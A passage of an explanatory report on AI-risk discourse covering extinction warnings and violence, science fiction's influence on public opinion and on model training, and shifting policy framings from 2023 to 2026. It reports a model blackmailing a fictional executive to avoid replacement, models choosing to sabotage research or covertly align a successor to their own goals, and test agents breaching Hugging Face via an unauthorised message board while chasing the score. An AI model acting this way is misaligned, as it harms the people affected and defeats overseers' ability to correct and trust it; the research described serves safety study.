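If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, fear of extinction helped him choose his target. It is much harder to say whether that fear made him violent. A person in acute psychosis who had never heard of AI risk might have harmed nobody, or might have attacked a politician. Altman has reason to care about the warnings in both cases, but they caused additional violence only if the attacker would otherwise have harmed nobody.

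The diagnosis does not rule out a role for the warnings. In *A False Dichotomy?* (2015), Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone terrorists with terrorists who acted in groups. About 32% of the lone attackers had a history of mental illness, against about 3% of the group members. Corner and Gill argued that many attackers are both mentally ill and ideological, so it is a mistake to treat these as competing explanations.

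Counting attacks won't tell us much for a long time. Suppose people would attack AI executives once a decade on average if nobody mentioned extinction. If the attacks came at random, about 26% of decades would still have two or more. If warnings doubled the rate, about 59% would. Two or more attacks in a decade would therefore be only weak evidence that warnings had doubled the rate, since that outcome is a little over twice as likely if they had. Nobody knows the true rate without warnings either, because there is no similar society in which AI spread just as fast and nobody predicted extinction.

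An enormous number of people hear these warnings without hurting anyone. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that Jacob Coxon's September 2026 warning got more than 100 million views on X in a day. This is consistent with Weiss-Blatt's claim that a very large audience will include a few people who act violently. If she is right, we can predict that an attack will happen somewhere, but not who will carry it out.

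Experiments on political language provide only limited evidence on this question. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors, such as politicians promising to "fight", raised support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities but had little effect on others. This fits the idea that the same words can affect a small minority very differently. But Kalmoe measured only whether people said they supported violence, which is very different from committing it, and extinction warnings usually contain no violent language.

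Other movements that believe lives are at stake may be a better guide, but they differ in how violent they have been. Opponents of abortion who regard it as mass killing have murdered eleven people in attacks on American clinics and their staff since 1993, although millions share the belief and never hurt anyone. Climate activists, who have also warned of extinction for years, have blocked roads and damaged property but hardly ever tried to kill anybody. The difference may be whether a movement singles out individuals as killers, which would be a reason to watch how campaigners talk about Altman. It may equally come from religion, politics or access to guns.

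Violent posts online are poor evidence too, because it isn't always clear who wrote them. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, describes an X account called "John Doomer", which posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's house. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who works for an industry watchdog, connected the account to Build American AI, the sister organisation of a political fund backed by the AI industry. If they are right, at least some of the violent talk people attribute to doomers came from the doomers' opponents.

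The trial could produce a full record of what Moreno-Gama read and wrote, which might show, when compared with his medical history, whether he became preoccupied with extinction before or after he fell ill. For the wider question, threats would be more useful to study than attacks because there are many more of them. AI companies could give independent researchers their records of threats against staff, sorted by stated motive, such as lost jobs, copied artwork, personal grudges or extinction. If warnings lead to violence, both threats that mention extinction and total threats should rise after a widely read warning like Coxon's. If threats that mention extinction rise but the total doesn't, the warnings are mostly giving angry people a new reason to cite.

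Researchers could also repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with extinction headlines and ask about violence afterwards. They would have to write the questions carefully, because Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that vague questions and inattentive respondents had made Americans look much more supportive of political violence than they were.

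## What science fiction does to beliefs about AI, and to AI models

Science fiction reaches far more people than any argument about AI does, so critics and campaigners assume that it shapes what the public believes, but they disagree about how. Some say it taught people to fear AI, some that it taught them to dismiss real warnings as film plots, and others that it gave them useful ways to think about machines nobody has built yet. A newer claim is that the stories also shape AI models, because developers train the models on them.

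### Three claims about audiences

Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, thinks people worry too much about rogue machines. On the website Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young quote him calling stories about killer robots "a dangerous way to think about A.I.", because stories influence decisions about real systems.

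In 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and their co-authors worried about the opposite, that people would dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction. The laughter in the White House briefing room in March 2023 suggests that their worry was justified, at least about journalists and press secretaries.

The third claim has popular and academic supporters. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* states the claim in its title and draws the lesson from the Terminator's killer robots. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) want to turn this use of science fiction into a laboratory method, in which volunteers try simulated versions of a future technology and researchers measure their behavior.

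These claims contradict each other only if they are about the same people. A film could make one viewer more afraid of AI and another more dismissive, and a survey of both would show no change on average.

### What people say they fear

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each linked to a matching fear by the question of control. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity on the way. They hope for a life free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will fulfil their desires but fear that people will then no longer need each other. They hope AI will give them power over others but fear that it will turn against them.

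In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 members of an online panel about these eight ideas and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. The table gives the ideas in shortened form.

| Idea | What respondents read, in short | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Machines replace the need for people | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Ease | Computers do more of our daily tasks | 53% | 13% | 48% |
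| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Alienation | We prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | AI medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | We become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

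In the question named "Uprising", respondents read only that computers might become more powerful than humans, with no mention of rebellion or deaths. Even so, 45% were concerned, while 30% thought it likely and 16% thought it unlikely. If films had turned the idea into a joke, more people would presumably have dismissed it. But respondents were slightly more worried about losing jobs and human company.

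The best-known fears about AI are only roughly the most worrying, although the two should match if people fear AI because of the stories they hear. Only 20% had heard that we might come to prefer AI to each other, yet it worried as many people as obsolescence, which 55% had heard of. (The two questions overlapped, which Cave and colleagues admit was an oversight.) The four best-known ideas were also the four that people thought most likely, so familiarity matches belief better than it matches worry. Hearing an idea often may make it believable, or people may talk most about what is already happening, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations. It also asked whether people had heard each idea "in the media or in conversation", which includes news as well as science fiction such as *The Terminator*.

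The survey also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction. They named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* six times and *The Terminator* twice. Spielberg's film may have come up more often because the question contained its title. Some who wrote "robots" may well have got the idea from a film without saying so, or without remembering it.

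The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report produced with Cave and Dihal's research centre, gives fiction a larger role. It credits the Terminator films with shaping the public's view of AI since 1984. The report draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, who thought popular stories give AI a human body too often and jump to utopia or catastrophe. They pointed out that studios pay for films that resemble earlier hits, and that a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story.

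The experts shared the worry that false alarms distract people from problems such as biased decisions and lost privacy. But some who discussed nuclear power thought fear had done some good there by making engineers take safety seriously. These are informed opinions, since the Royal Society did not set out to measure the effects of stories.

The Royal Society's announcement of *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat who is a friend to Japanese children. Japanese respondents have been among the least nervous about AI in international polls, which fits the claim that stories teach fear. But Japan also has a shrinking workforce, which makes robots more welcome, and stories about friendly robots may be popular there because people already liked machines.

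### Testing the effect on viewers

Comparisons between individuals have the same problem. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a national survey in which watching science fiction was associated with particular attitudes to AI. But people who already find machines fascinating or alarming may choose to watch more films about them.

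It is also hard to decide what a film teaches. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* surveyed visitors to a London cinema event about which robot films they had seen, and classed the films as positive or negative. It put Spielberg's *A.I.*, in which a robot boy longs for his mother's love, in the same category as *The Terminator*.

Carpenter and Young avoided the first problem by assigning people at random. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons. Before answering, half of them ticked the films and series they had seen on a list of hits, which included several about killer robots. The other half got the list after the questions. The experiment also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in the questions changed people's answers.

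Neither the label nor the reminder of films made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just been reminded of films, but this was true only of the keenest fans.

The study randomized only the reminder, so the link between the number of films seen and opposition is only a correlation. A reminder is also much weaker than a film. Most American adults have known about the Terminator for decades. If it frightened them in 1984, it frightened people in both halves of the sample, so comparing the halves can't reveal that effect.

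In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban on autonomous weapons was the same whether or not the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". This counts against the idea that campaigners scared the public with the name, and she concluded that they were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". The name didn't reduce opposition to the weapons either, as it would be expected to if people laughed off dangers that sound like something from a film.

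In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch the whole of either *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends his robot carer, or a similar film without robots. On a five-point scale, students who saw the robot film rated their idea of what such robots do as about one point clearer than the other students did, and the difference was nearly as large two weeks later. But they were no more willing than the other students to use such a robot.

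This is the most direct support for the claim that fiction helps people think, but it is modest. The students rated their own clarity, and nobody checked whether their new ideas about robots were accurate. Watching *The Terminator* might also make someone feel much clearer about AI. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a film in which technology punishes human pride might have had a less positive effect.

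They also describe two other experiments. In one, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. In the other, readers used information from a story to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story had a fantastical setting. People seem to discount what they learn from worlds unlike their own, which would limit both the fear and the understanding they take from a robot film.

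Fiction may have more influence on what people think is justified. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments in which dystopian stories made people readier to justify radical political action, especially violence, without lowering their trust in politics. The stories were not about AI, so the experiments give only a hint that a film about AI might make people readier to justify such action, as critics say extinction warnings do.

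None of these experiments asked people how likely they thought extinction was. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), however, 89 people estimated the probability of an AI existential risk before and after a non-fiction event at Harvard. The average estimate rose by six percentage points, with 29 people raising theirs, six lowering theirs and the rest making no change. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. The study had no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. But Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments with headlines also found that non-fiction raised people's estimate of the danger, if only slightly. Fiction may have a similar effect, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the confident claims on all sides suggest.

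### Two films that reached presidents

A film can matter because someone powerful watches it, even if it doesn't change public opinion. Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983, the weekend it opened. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer, which nearly starts a nuclear war because it can't distinguish its war game from a real war.

The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what happened next in *Dark Territory* (2016), his history of cyberwar. A few days later, Reagan described the plot to a room full of advisers and members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey looked into it and answered a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security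 of government computers.

Kaplan also explains that the film was so close to the truth because its screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had been warning about such break-ins since 1967. So the film brought the president an expert's warning that had not reached him through 16 years of technical papers and meetings. But the directive covered only intruders, not the other half of the plot, in which the computer almost starts a war by itself.

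Joe Biden is a weaker example of science fiction changing someone's beliefs about AI. When he signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not been worried before, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

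Reed also said fake images of Biden and his dog, and software that clones a voice from three seconds of speech, had already made an impression on the president. The White House had called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May, two months before the film opened. The film may have added to Biden's concern, but Reed did not link it to anything in the order.

People still tell both stories because a policy followed. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president, and nobody keeps track of the ones that had no effect on policy.

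### Stories as training data

Developers also train language models on science fiction and much of what people have written about it. They first pretrain a base model on a huge collection of text, then post-train it to act as a helpful assistant. If most text about AI describes machines that lie, scheme and resist shutdown, a model told it is an AI may predict that it should do the same. The alignment researcher Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025.

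In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models that differed only in what they had learned about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, making it tiny by commercial standards. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, including mentions of villains such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% extra text written by other AI systems. One set of extra documents showed AIs behaving badly in difficult situations, and the other showed them behaving well. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

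The researchers then gave each base model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, based on the forecast *AI 2027*, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The extra documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios but not others.

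| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, scenarios the extra documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. They worked almost as well on scenarios that no document covered, so the model had not just memorised the right answers.

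The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Extra text about misbehaving AIs added six points on the scenarios it covered and nothing on the others. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so even the worst result looks more like random choice than consistent misbehavior. Removing text about AI helped a good deal, but the blocklist removed general discussion of AI as well as text about AI villains, and either could explain the improvement.

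Tice and colleagues next gave every model the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The gap was 25 percentage points, down from 36 before post-training.

Oddly, the model with the extra bad examples was less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary one. Perhaps it is easier to train a model out of bad behaviour that it already recognises. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

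The researchers had the resources to train each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Their models were also too weak to be tested on anything more realistic than choosing between two answers. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the added documents mixed stories with imitation news and research. Much of the internet's text about treacherous AI is safety research, forecasts and essays like Yudkowsky's. If such text does make models behave badly, the warnings may contribute as well as the novels.

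### Claude and the blackmail tests

Anthropic made a similar claim about its own model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2026. In tests the year before, the model had often blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to replace it. Anthropic attributed this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The Next Web reported the same explanation in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

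The technical post behind the headlines, *Teaching Claude Why*, is more careful. In it, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident, the model might have picked it up from training in other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests Claude acted on its own and used tools. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

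The researchers' first evidence came from a related test in which the AI can sabotage cancer research. They called the AI in the scenario either Claude or something else. The model misbehaved fairly often as Claude but much more often under the other names, as one would expect if safety training had shaped a character called Claude but not the model's general idea of an AI.

The second piece of evidence came from the remedy. The researchers had a model write stories in which an AI follows the principles in Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Further training on these stories reduced misbehaviour in the tests, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

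This supports the view that pretraining matters, but it doesn't show that science fiction in particular does. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but their experiments added good stories and did not test the effect of removing the bad ones.

Another remedy, which used no stories, worked even better. The researchers trained Claude on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as about 85 million tokens of practice on temptations like those in the tests. Examples in which the AI simply resisted temptation reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. Evidently, a model can learn not to blackmail people in several ways, so the success of one of them is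 weak evidence of where the blackmail came from.

It is fair to complain that the one-line version that made the news blames novelists for Anthropic's own product. Anthropic chose the training text and designed the safety training, and Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had argued in 2023 that accountability lies with the builders. The complaint is less fair to the technical post, which mainly describes a gap that Anthropic had left and how the company filled it.

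The blackmail also has an explanation that doesn't depend on stories. Russell's coffee-fetching robot disables its off switch only so that it can finish its task. In a sample that Kutasov and colleagues print, a model whose assigned goal is to serve American interests justifies blackmail on the grounds that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", which is almost exactly the robot's reasoning. The model might have worked this out from its goal or copied it from one of the many texts that explain how such a robot would think, and we can't tell which from its words. So neither set of experiments shows that a model trained without stories about evil machines would be safe. They also don't show that good stories would restrain a system far more capable than today's, and Kutasov and colleagues say that nobody has solved that problem.

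The experiments by Tice and colleagues don't support the idea that writers should stop describing dangerous AI in case models learn from it. Adding good examples did much more than deleting nearly everything about AI, and developers can add them without asking novelists or safety researchers to keep quiet. In many of the good examples, the AI considers doing something harmful, works out why it would be wrong, and decides against it.

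## How the framing of AI risk changed, 2023–2026

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In February 2025 the American vice-president told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down, and the American president was refusing. AI systems became more capable throughout those years, so growing capability alone does not explain how the framing of the danger changed.

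Five frames became prominent in turn. None of them ever disappeared, and people who preferred one often borrowed from another.

| Frame | Most prominent | The problem | Who is responsible | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction as a global priority | 2023 | AI might wipe out humanity | Nobody in particular | International cooperation, research and testing |
| Acceleration | Late 2023 and 2024 | Delay costs lives and wealth | "Doomers" and regulators | Build faster |
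| Competition | 2025 | A rival country, above all China, gets ahead | The rival, and rules that hold back companies at home | Fewer rules, more data centres, limits on chip exports |
| Extinction unless everyone stops | Late 2025 | Any superintelligence that people build with present methods will kill everyone | Whoever builds it | A worldwide ban |
| Pacing | 2026 | AI improves faster than the safeguards | Companies racing each other, and governments that let them | Outside evaluators, checkpoints and a legal power to halt development |

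### Extinction as a global priority

The Center for AI Safety kept its statement of 30 May 2023 to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign. The Future of Life Institute had collected signatures in 2015 by leaving out extinction, whereas the 2023 statement names extinction and leaves out nearly everything else, including who is to blame and what policies to adopt. Its comparison with nuclear war might suggest treaties and inspectors, but a signatory could just as easily have had more research funding in mind.

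Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked as codebreakers. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not mention extinction, and Sunak had said the week before that people did not need to lose sleep over that risk. The signatories said that the companies building the models had a particularly strong responsibility for their safety, and some of those companies agreed to let governments test models before release.

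Others were already disputing how the risks of AI should be described. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not "existential" for him. She accepted that AI could endanger humanity but wanted the word to cover present harms too.

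### Acceleration and the word "doomer"

An opposing movement, whose members called themselves effective accelerationists, had formed online. Its best-known voice was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos". In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published a manifesto with a similar message, arguing that delaying AI leads to deaths. He listed both existential risk and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress, although AI ethicists often criticise extinction warnings.

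Accelerationists called their opponents "decels" and "doomers". "Doomer" had earlier meant someone who expected civilisation to collapse when cheap oil ran out or the climate changed. The word describes a temperament, so people can use it to dismiss a warning without answering the argument. It also covers everyone from those who put the chance of extinction at 10% and want audits to those who put it at 99% and want airstrikes. People who feared AI made the label easier to apply by joking about their own "p(doom)", the probability they gave to extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

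On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors said he had not been consistently candid with them, but much of the press described the dismissal as a coup by doomers against accelerationists. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Whatever the board's real reasons, the episode led investors to see worry about AI as a business risk.

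Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later blamed some of this reaction on the people who had warned about AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalled that when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top". He thought a backlash was inevitable because they had used the language of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The essay itself opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, and its section on AI that escapes control is headed with HAL's line "I'm sorry, Dave".

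Amodei's account is plausible, but it rests on his impression, and he was not a neutral observer. A backlash was likely anyway, because investors had put enormous sums into AI and any rules threatened their returns.

### Winning the race

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, which made it easier to argue that the United States should not slow down.

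The organisers of the Paris summit that February had already dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, Trump's vice-president, said he was there to talk about opportunity instead. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He also urged governments to check whether safety rules requested by large companies would mainly protect those companies. Critics such as Meredith Whittaker had raised a similar suspicion in 2023, though she wanted tougher action against the companies and Vance wanted less regulation.

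About sixty countries signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. An international scientific report on AI risks, which the governments at Bletchley had commissioned, came out just before the summit and had little influence on it. That July the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race".

People could still talk about catastrophe in this frame if they presented it as a security problem, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did in March 2025 when they proposed deterrence by sabotage. But when the risk of losing control of AI becomes another reason to watch China, it is hard to ask whether winning the race would be safe for the winner.

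### A book with its conclusion in the title

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, seven months after Vance's speech. They returned to the 2023 statement's warning of extinction but made it more specific. They argued that extinction would not require bad intentions from AI developers, because current methods give nobody control over what an AI ends up wanting. They concluded that it does not matter whether an American or a Chinese company builds superhuman AI first, and that the only adequate remedy is for every country to stop developing it.

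The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Stephen Fry and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke praised it in advance, which shows how far the argument had spread beyond the mailing lists. *The Guardian*'s reviewer found it clear and alarming. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found it readable but thought the argument had a fatal flaw, and Steven Levy of *Wired* thought the proposed remedies were even more far-fetched than the catastrophe. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker argued that the authors were helping the industry they opposed by taking its grandest claims at face value.

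Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, took the danger seriously but objected that the case still depends on AI making a sudden leap in ability, which the authors had once argued for at length and now mostly took for granted. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems before they build a dangerous one. The authors reply that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, but they offer mainly parables and a fictional scenario to reviewers who wanted evidence.

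In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The demand went much further than the six-month pause that had seemed radical two years earlier, but it had almost no effect on governments.

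### Incidents and pacing

In January 2026 Amodei called for limited rules rather than a slowdown, and wrote that much stronger action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He rejected the claim that AI would inevitably seek power, because he thought it treated a vague argument about incentives as proof. But he thought systems as unpredictable as today's could still cause disaster if they became capable and persistent enough.

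By June, Amodei was more impatient. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared politicians to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet his neighbour. He observed that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

In July it came to light that AI agents had broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached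 three organisations during badly configured tests.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's view that the Hugging Face attack did little tangible damage, but that more capable systems behaving the same way could do far more. The agents resembled Wiener's bottle factory much more than Skynet. They attacked Hugging Face because it helped them get a good score, not out of hostility. The attack does not show that such systems would kill anyone, but it does show that AI agents breaking into a stranger's computers is no longer just a thought experiment.

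On 12 September Amodei asked the industry to slow down. His call came a few days after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to the Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Altman and Musk quickly agreed. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also signed a letter that year called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter suggests that opinion inside the companies had changed since 2023, when OpenAI's staff rallied behind a chief executive whom the press cast as the victim of doomers, though the two groups were different and were responding to different questions.

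Amodei wanted to pace AI development rather than halt it indefinitely. According to NDTV Profit, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to employees', that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments seek an agreement with China and other countries. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need to show evidence of particular safety properties before continuing. The extra time would go into improving monitoring, alignment research, tests, and tools for seeing what happens inside a model. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers, as Yudkowsky had wanted, but assumes that they can meet it.

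Trump rejected the CEOs' call for a slowdown within two days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that he told journalists at his Irish golf resort that whoever wins with AI wins. The Times of Israel quoted him as saying that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that he saw AI mainly as a contest with China, and that he and his allies considered the warnings overblown or self-serving. He was answering the warnings of 2026 with the 2025 framing of AI as a race, which gave him a ready reply even to the heads of the companies he expected to win it.

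The companies tried again on 30 November. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models, and to stop companies from using their newest models to train successors for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in one respect by proposing limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence could become. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it was far enough beyond our understanding. Den Otter had made nearly the same objection to Yudkowsky's plan for a friendly superintelligence in 1999.

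The companies had only partly changed. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay and had just raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares. Amodei also supported three bills to restrict exports of advanced technology, one of which would ban sales of some Nvidia chips to China for 18 months. His pacing proposal therefore kept part of the competition frame, since American companies can slow down more comfortably if their Chinese rivals are further behind.

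### What researchers have counted

The best measurements cover only the beginning of this period. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles published by 18 popular English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

They worked with "semantic frames", which are smaller than the frames in the table above. A semantic frame is the kind of situation a word brings to mind, along with the roles in it. In the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", "warning" brings to mind a speaker (the artists) and a topic (using the images). A program labelled the situations in 49,120 sentences about AI, and the researchers picked out those about danger, deception, weapons and crime. Two people then read 200 danger sentences from each period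 and judged what part AI played.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all semantic frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences in which AI was the source of the danger (each reader's count) | 35%, 31% | 64%, 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI (each reader's count) | 13%, 16% | 28%, 30.5% |

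Coverage rose more than sixfold, although the abstract says tenfold. The rise in the share of articles with a danger frame overstates the change in framing, because the average article also mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times instead of 8.8. If each mention had the same independent chance of carrying a danger frame, the extra mentions alone would have raised that share from 37.7% to about 47%. Danger frames as a share of all semantic frames, a measure that doesn't have this problem, rose by about a quarter.

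AI's role changed much more. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the danger sentences before ChatGPT and about two thirds afterwards. Many of the new sentences were about fraud and cheating, and many others warned of AI without saying what it might do. The figures show that the news became more alarmed about AI, but not how much of the alarm was about extinction, which Ryazanov and colleagues did not count separately.

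In news coverage, the share of sentences that portrayed AI as something that thinks or speaks, like a character in a film, fell from 3.2% to 2.3%. Mentions of leaders and of people making statements became more common, probably because reporters quoted executives, politicians and experts more often.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, cover a longer period, analysing 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts up to April 2023. A program grouped words that appear in similar contexts into topics. One Twitter topic, labelled "Existential Risk" by the researchers, centred on "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". In the newspapers, the program grouped words such as "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons" and the campaign against killer robots. Journalists evidently wrote about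 these two dangers in much the same language, although campaigners had tried for years to keep them separate.

The researchers also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times. They found three recurring disputes: whether AI should follow rules that experts write or learn from data, whether it is a tool or more like a colleague, and whether to slow down or speed up its development. The third dispute was under way before ChatGPT. One man said in 2021 that the most ethical thing people could do was to "perpetuate fully sapient and sentient intelligence", a view the Extropians might have expressed in 1998. Interviewees who discussed morality mostly stressed only the benefits or only the risks. Another interviewee said in 2023 that he completely stopped paying attention when he heard words like "catastrophic".

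Anthis and colleagues suggest how a warning can help the people it opposes. A warning that superintelligence is coming and therefore needs strict rules gets shortened as it spreads, until investors hear only that superintelligence is coming. Their example is Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This fits the history, since Yudkowsky wanted to prevent a race but helped inspire one of the main competitors. But it is only one case, and the researchers say their methods can't support strong claims about causes.

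Neither study covers the Paris summit or the incidents of 2026, and the tweets stop a month before the extinction statement. A claim that the whole public conversation moved from extinction to competition and back therefore rests mostly on selected speeches, laws and headlines.

### Which message moves people

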